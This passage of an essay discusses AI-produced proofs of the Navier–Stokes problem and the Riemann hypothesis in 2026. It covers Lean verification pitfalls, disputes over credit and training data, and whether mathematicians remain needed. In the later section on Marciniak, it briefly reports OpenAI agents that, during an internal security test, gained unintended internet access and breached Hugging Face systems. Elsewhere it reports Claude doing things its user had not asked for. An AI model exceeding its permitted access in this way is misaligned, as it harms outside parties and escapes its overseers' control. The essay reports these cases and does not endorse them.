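The second mistake is in the definition of a smooth force, which may be hundreds of lines from the header. If the definition allows rough forces, the header still looks correct, but the proof no longer has to overcome the obstacle that stopped Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

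The third and worst mistake is a definition of a solution that contains two contradictory conditions. Nothing can satisfy such a definition, so it is trivially true that no smooth solution exists, and a few lines of Lean can prove it. The same mistake is possible in any theorem asserting that something does not exist.

All three versions would compile, so a reviewer who checks the header also has to check every definition it depends on. This is still far less work than refereeing 160 pages, and Lean can help. The reviewer could ask for a proof that a fluid at rest with no force acting on it counts as a solution, as it should. That proof is impossible if the definition contradicts itself. The reviewer could also ask for a proof that a particular rough force fails the definition of smoothness.

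A Lean proof can also compile with a marked gap, which produces only a warning, or with assumptions its authors added. This is easy to check, because a single command lists the assumptions behind a theorem, including any gaps, but someone has to run it.

With those additions, Naskręcki's argument holds for correctness, which is all he claimed for it. Referees also judge whether a result is new and important, and whether the right people are credited. In Karpacz he had said that the scientific world would take a long time to confirm the solution in the traditional way, and the Lean code does little to speed up those other judgments.

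### Credit and training data

The dispute over credit began before OpenAI's announcement. Late on 7 September Buckmaster published a statement about his work with Alpöge, for which they had used OpenAI's models among others. They had meant to spend longer on the write-up but released it early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised that one of their three papers "can only be described as AI slop".

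OpenAI acknowledged that on 1 September it heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that these rumours helped inspire its own attempt. (Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes, though they say they have an unverified proof for an easier version.) More seriously, Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI or its agents may have benefited from work he and Alpöge had done inside its products. He also mentioned a prompt that, according to Scientific American, "had been sent in the past few days", after OpenAI had learned of their work.

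OpenAI denied the allegations. It conceded priority for the Euler result and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the use of its products had helped improve its models.

Naskręcki said in Karpacz that he did not know every detail, and he described the worry as a suspicion that some of the mathematicians' ideas had gone into training the model. In the interview he called it speculation. GRYOnline.pl's *OpenAI ogłasza przełom w jednym z najtrudniejszych problemów matematyki* was less cautious, saying "information" had emerged that the company trained its model on the two scientists' calculations.

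He had also looked at both solutions and found them "not identical" but not entirely separate. He pointed out that research groups working on the same problem often arrive at similar ideas in parallel. A more specific explanation is that both teams built on the published method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Their proofs will therefore resemble each other even if neither team saw the other's work, so the resemblance is weak evidence about the training data. Better evidence would be a trick that appears in both proofs and in the pair's private sessions with OpenAI's models, but nowhere in the earlier literature. OpenAI's records of the model's training data would also help, but outsiders don't have them.

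He said the question of whom the Clay Mathematics Institute would recognise was a "big personal drama" and expected it to puzzle the institute for many weeks. OpenAI had said that it would not claim the million dollars, but this left the question largely open, because mathematicians care more about the recognition. In December, Geekweek's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* reported that the institute did not know whom to pay for the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had proved with Claude in November.

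Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, gave a different answer from either side, calling Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. In November, Wojciech Dybalski, a mathematician at Naskręcki's university, made a similar point about Yang–Mills. He thought that if the prize went to whoever had contributed most, it would have to go to Tadeusz Bałaban, whose methods from the 1980s the AI teams had extended.

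The dispute makes Naskręcki's advice to join in harder to act on. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identified the problem as whether researchers can safely use the leading companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. In March, Naskręcki himself had given GPT-5.4 an idea he was still developing. Mathematicians may fall behind if they avoid these tools, but using them may mean handing ideas to a competitor with 10,000 agents. A university could reduce the risk by running open-weight models on its own computers, though these models are weaker.

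### Truth and publicity

Szułdrzyński (2026), in *Wielki przełom AI czy wielki PR?*, a column in the daily Rzeczpospolita, thought it too early to say whether AI had solved the problem, but he could already see that the technology giants were competing over breakthroughs, promises and publicity as well as better models. He contrasted truth, which he defined with Aristotle as the agreement of a statement with reality, with PR, which can rest on truth or just as well on lies and manipulation. On social media, the column appeared under a blunter headline to the effect that truth was losing to PR.

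Naskręcki agreed with him about the motive, telling PAP that OpenAI wanted to achieve such a feat for the publicity and did not especially care about developing mathematics. He did not think this counted against the proof, and said one had to admit objectively that the company had presented a documented solution to the full problem.

Naskręcki has the stronger argument about the proof itself. A Lean file works the same way whatever its author's motives are, and a hostile mathematician can run it. The theorem counts as true by Szułdrzyński's own definition of truth. Szułdrzyński's objection has more force against the rest of the announcement. The information about the cost, the amount of human guidance and the origin of the training data all comes from OpenAI, and no program can check it. Someone would also need this information to say how close AI has come to replacing mathematicians.

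### Whether anyone has to understand it

Naskręcki expected a flood of AI proofs of all sorts of conjectures and called this a very difficult situation for mathematicians. Lean can filter out the false proofs, but the correct ones may still be badly written. Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him as "the most horrendous I have ever read". A journal that received a thousand correct proofs of that quality would still have to decide which were worth reading.

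Naskręcki said that people understood the Navier–Stokes proof poorly for now and that mathematicians could spend years analyzing it. This led him to ask, without giving an answer, whether people have to understand mathematics for it to be used and whether they have to develop it themselves.

The first question seems fairly easy to answer. Engineers rely every day on theorems they have never read the proofs of, and they only need to understand what a theorem states and when it applies. It would make little practical difference if nobody else had read the proof either, as long as Lean had checked it.

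Navier–Stokes is a poor example of useful mathematics. Knowing that an idealised fluid can blow up will not help anyone build a better aircraft. The result is valuable mainly for what people can learn from it about the equations, and if nobody understands the proof, they learn only that blow-up is possible. Explaining machine proofs of such results could therefore keep mathematicians busy for a while, at least until models explain them better.

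Naskręcki was also asking less of people than he had in June, when he said in his Warsaw lecture that AI does not take over their responsibility for "understanding, verification, and choice". In September he was content to leave most of the verification of a proof to Lean, and he asked whether understanding was necessary. The two positions are compatible, because he was advising individuals in June and talking about a whole science in September.

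He also said that some of his colleagues were "beginning to see" that doing classical mathematics entirely without AI tools would soon stop making sense. He attributed the view to them, but his wording suggests that he shares it. The claim does not rule out a future role for mathematicians who use AI.

The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence on both sides of the debate about the future of mathematicians. Its central strategy came from two people who worked without AI and took an analytic approach that didn't rely on computers, when most of the field did. If they had relied on computers too, the AI agents might have had no such method to extend. But the two did not get to finish the problem themselves. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that AI had not suited his way of working until recently, and added, "I'll have to adapt, clearly."

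## Whether mathematicians will still be needed

On 16 September 2026, eight days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Naskręcki spoke at the AI Summit PJAIT in Warsaw. In *AI Summit PJAIT 2026*, Chum (2026) had advertised the event as a debate about how well AI models reason, with the physicist Andrzej Dragan and the novelist Jacek Dukaj among the other speakers. Naskręcki asked whether there would still be mathematicians in five, ten or twenty years, or whether human mathematics was in decline. WP Tech's *Sztuczna inteligencja a matematycy. Czy grozi nam ponura przyszłość?* (2026) describes the lecture in the journalist's words, so some details may not be Naskręcki's.

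### The Daniel scenario

Naskręcki imagined an AI named Daniel that absorbs every paper on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post their work before a journal accepts it, and then solves a seemingly impossible problem in 100 hours. OpenAI's agents had just done roughly this with Navier–Stokes.

If an AI can finish a researcher's work from the published part of it, researchers have a reason to hide what they know. They might give up language models and even talk less to one another. In what WP Tech calls the really pessimistic version, AIs then solve problems, publish the proofs and review them without people. Mathematicians can't follow the intermediate steps, so they lose access to the new mathematics, and their numbers fall as the machines solve more. Eventually a hallucinating AI treats a passage of Homer's *Odyssey* as an equation and builds it into its work, and nobody notices that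 the solutions are no longer correct.

This was a warning about what could happen, not Naskręcki's forecast. A week earlier in Karpacz he had urged mathematicians to join in. The programme in Komisja Informatyki i Automatyki PAN w Poznaniu's *AI for Science* (2026) lists a lecture by him on 23 October that presents the AI revolution in mathematics as "the beginning of a new era", which suggests he expects the subject to continue.

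### What has happened so far

AI already finishes work that other people started, and a rival company can be beaten to a result this way just as a professor can. The Navier–Stokes proof extended a method that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November, may be another case. According to GeekWeek's *Wyścig o milion dolarów z AI. Matematycy wątpią w sens dalszej pracy* (2026), it builds on a weaker result that researchers at OpenAI had proved the month before.

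There is much less evidence that researchers are hiding their results, and in the best-documented case, mathematicians released a proof before they had finished working on the text. Alessandro Masullo had worked without AI for almost 12 years on a proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. Nauka w Polsce's *Równolegle z AI dowód hipotezy Riemanna przedstawił człowiek; prace trwały 12 lat* (2026) reports that he and his former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, had planned another year of work on the text. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, they let Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, post the 940-page draft on a blog. Conrad told The Washington Post that if they kept quiet, people would come to believe that human creativity requires AI. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also rushed out their papers in September.

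Publishing early makes sense in these cases. Hiding a result protects it only if the AI needs that result. Claude did not need Masullo's manuscript, and Masullo lost the chance to be first by waiting. Suppose that each month there is a 5 percent chance that someone with a strong model announces the same theorem. A mathematician who spends a year polishing a proof in private then has about a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.95^12) of not being first. People who believe in odds like these will publish sooner and in a rougher state. Page 522 of Masullo's draft still has a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros.

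Secrecy is more useful to someone who has the one missing idea and needs time to develop it. It also helps people who write tests, and Naskręcki himself left a result unpublished for FrontierMath. Other mathematicians are protesting openly, which is very different from refusing to share results. *Definitely NOT AI!*, a page on the University of Pavia's mathematics site, links to several declarations on AI in mathematics and a petition from Caltech. Its author is "very scared" but doubts that the declarations will have any effect.

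AI also does some of the reviewing. About eight hours after posting Masullo's draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of various AI models. A human referee would not have got far into the 940 pages in that time. But people decided to run those models and report what they found, and people also organised the checks on Alpöge's proof, whereas in the pessimistic scenario they would no longer be involved at all.

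Mathematicians have lost even more access to proofs. Nauka w Polsce's *Hipoteza Riemanna i AI. Testy kodu wskazują na jego poprawność* (2026) mentions a footnote in which Alpöge says that an attempt to generate the proof in ordinary prose passed 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, that would take almost 14 years to read. The Lean proof itself had 17 million lines. On 25 November a version with 76,000 lines appeared, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). That is still about 1,500 pages of dense code, but less than half a percent of the original, so the first version of a machine proof may be far harder to read than it needs to be.

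There is no evidence yet that the number of mathematicians has fallen. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) reported on 28 November that researchers feared for their jobs, but two or three months is too short for that fear to affect the number of university posts. Universities also employ mathematicians to teach, and would still need them to do so even if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. If numbers fall, the first sign will probably be fewer applications for doctoral places, because students who start now have to guess what the job will look like in four or five years.

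### How an error could survive a machine check

The *Odyssey* example is the easiest part of the scenario to dismiss, at least for proofs in Lean. A line of Homer is not a valid expression, so Lean would reject the proof. The line could get through only if AIs wrote their proofs in ordinary prose and other AIs refereed them. That could happen, since models trained on much the same data may miss the same errors.

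The checking program could also have a bug, so the usual defence is to run several. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reported on the day of the announcement that independently written programs had accepted Alpöge's proof, so any false step would have to have been missed by all of them. He also reported that its main theorem matched the standard formulation of the hypothesis and used no assumptions beyond the usual logical foundations.

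The standard formulation is very short. Lean's mathematical library has stated it in roughly this form:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The zeta function encodes information about the prime numbers. The statement in the code is that if the function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes 1 explicitly.

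In the Daniel scenario nobody reads statements like this one, so an error could arise without any fault in Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, for example, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a correct theorem. If an AI proves that a − b = 0 for natural numbers a and b, it has shown only that a is no larger than b. A second AI could then mistakenly summarise the result in English as "a equals b". Every file would still compile, and a third AI could rely on the summary when deciding which problem to attempt next or whether a cipher is secure.

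A specialist would catch this in a minute, so the errors at the end of the scenario arise only if too few people are left who can read a formal statement. Keeping enough people for that is much easier than keeping enough to read every proof.

### What he said about the Riemann proof

Naskręcki's comments to PAP on 24 November are better evidence of what he expects. He said the proof was correct to a degree that traditionally written proofs do not usually reach. But he called its form "still far from ideal" and said mathematicians still lacked a deep understanding of all its ideas.

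According to the known outline, Claude played a large part in those ideas. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in geometry over finite number systems. One way to prove it is Stepanov's method, which uses a specially built polynomial to limit how many points can satisfy an equation. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeated ones. In (x − 1)², for example, the zero at 1 has multiplicity 2, so it counts twice. If the polynomial has a zero of multiplicity m at every such point, there can be at most D/m points. With degree 100 and multiplicity 10, there are at most ten.

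Alpöge wanted something equally powerful for ordinary whole numbers. By his account, as Nauka w Polsce reports it, Claude proposed long chains of theta lifts, which carry information from one mathematical structure to another. Successive steps were meant to raise the multiplicity. For a sum up to X, the chain would have around √X steps, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

This challenges Naskręcki's 2025 claim that AI cannot create new concepts. Theta lifts are decades old, so he could still call the chains a very clever recombination. But here a person supplied the analogy and the AI supplied the device meant to make it work, nearly the reverse of the roles he had described. Tomasz Miller, a mathematician at the Jagiellonian University, said in Nauka w Polsce's *Badacz* (2026) that mathematicians would need a long time to find out whether the proof contains radically new ideas or an ingenious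 use of known mathematics.

Miller also said that Alpöge at first suggested ideas and chose which paths to follow, but that Claude later began doing things he had not asked for and led him through the proof. According to Miller, nobody now understands the proof, not even Alpöge.

Naskręcki saw the proof as a sign of a "great and deep structural change" in mathematics. He told Nauka w Polsce that AI models would increasingly take part in discoveries and "probably soon even make them completely autonomously". He called this a great challenge that also offered hope of much faster scientific discovery.

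In March he had described himself as "the leader of ideas", but his words about autonomous discovery come close to predicting that AI will replace mathematicians. He gave no date for "soon", and a discovery could mean either a proof of a conjecture that people chose or a new theory that nobody asked for. OpenAI's agents had arguably managed the first with Navier–Stokes, so his prediction is much bolder if he meant the second.

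### His map of the proof

Naskręcki had already released a tool for studying the proof when PAP published his comments, four days after Alpöge's announcement. He described it on social media as an interactive map of all the Lean declarations (named definitions or theorems) and proofs in the formalisation. Users can search the map, see where each one lies and how it connects with others, and follow links to the source code. He planned to update it with every new version of the proof.

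The map places declarations by means of semantic embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is to treat them as arrows and measure the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose three theorems have the lists (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−4, 3). The first two score 24/25, or 0.96, so they probably concern the same subject. The first and the third score 0. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a program has to flatten them into a picture, which distorts some distances.

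Someone studying one aspect of the proof can therefore find the related parts together on the map, even if they are millions of lines apart in the code. But closeness on the map reflects similar meaning rather than logical dependence. Two theorems about theta lifts may be side by side although neither uses the other, while a crucial step may rely on a lemma on the far side of the map. Readers therefore also need to see which results depend on which.

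Naskręcki hoped the map would help people put the code in order and understand its structure at both a high and a low level. This suggests that mathematicians would have quite a lot to do after a machine proof. They could work out what each region is for, give it a name, remove duplicated lemmas and write an account that other people can follow. The lemmas that thousands of later steps depend on would be a good place to begin, because they probably include the main ideas, along with plenty of routine algebra. Specialists could then try those ideas on other problems, which is how a proof usually benefits the rest of mathematics.

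He was also preparing a system for zooming in on fragments of the proof, and he wrote that he was reading parts of it with bated breath. He likened this to watching "alien species of animals". Studying a proof after the AI has finished it doesn't fit neatly under either collaboration or replacement. Once models can explain a proof in fewer than 250,000 pages, they may take over this work too.

### Marciniak and Miller

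Marcin Marciniak, dean of the faculty of mathematics, physics and informatics at the University of Gdańsk, took a calmer view than the one in the Daniel scenario. In *AI przejmie kontrolę nad światem?*, an interview published by naTemat.pl on 21 September, he discussed the dangers of AI, including the danger to his own job. He told people not to exaggerate, since they had equipped themselves with new tools. He had noticed that alarming warnings tend to come just before a company launches a model, and he suspected clever marketing.

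Marciniak's suspicion is reasonable, but the timing is weak evidence. If four companies each launch a model every three months, there is a launch about every three weeks, so a warning made at a random time will often come close to one. He did not dismiss the risks. He discussed a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, during an internal security test, gained unintended access to the internet and breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents had gone beyond expectations but had not taken control.

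If AI is a tool, mathematicians are still the people who use it, much as in Naskręcki's 2025 calculator comparison. That was easier to believe in September than after Miller described a model that led its user through a proof. The threat to mathematicians' jobs can't be dismissed as marketing either, because the proofs are correct.

Miller accepted that the change was large and thought human mathematics would have to "reinvent itself" a little. He said the new way of doing mathematics was better in some respects and worse in others, because understanding still matters most to mathematicians. Famous conjectures have been valuable partly because attempts to prove them produce ideas and tools. On that view, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understands would give mathematicians only part of what they wanted.

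This helps explain why he took Masullo's attempt seriously. He compared the two proofs to "two climbing routes to the same peak", and Nauka w Polsce reports that he wanted mathematicians to examine Masullo's as thoroughly as Claude's. For now, the comparison is too generous to Masullo, because Lean has verified Alpöge and Claude's proof, while Masullo's draft lacks a full statement and proof of its main theorems, and an earlier attempt of his had serious gaps. GeekWeek also overstated the human effort by calling the draft a proof by Masullo and Conrad, although according to Nauka w Polsce, Conrad had read and commented on it.

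Masullo, however, was attempting a more general theorem than Alpöge's, which covers the zeta function and its relatives, the Dirichlet functions. Masullo's would cover the larger family of Hecke functions. If his method can be repaired, it would prove more than Claude's did, in a form written for people to read. Whoever repairs it may well use AI, as the readers who found its problems did.
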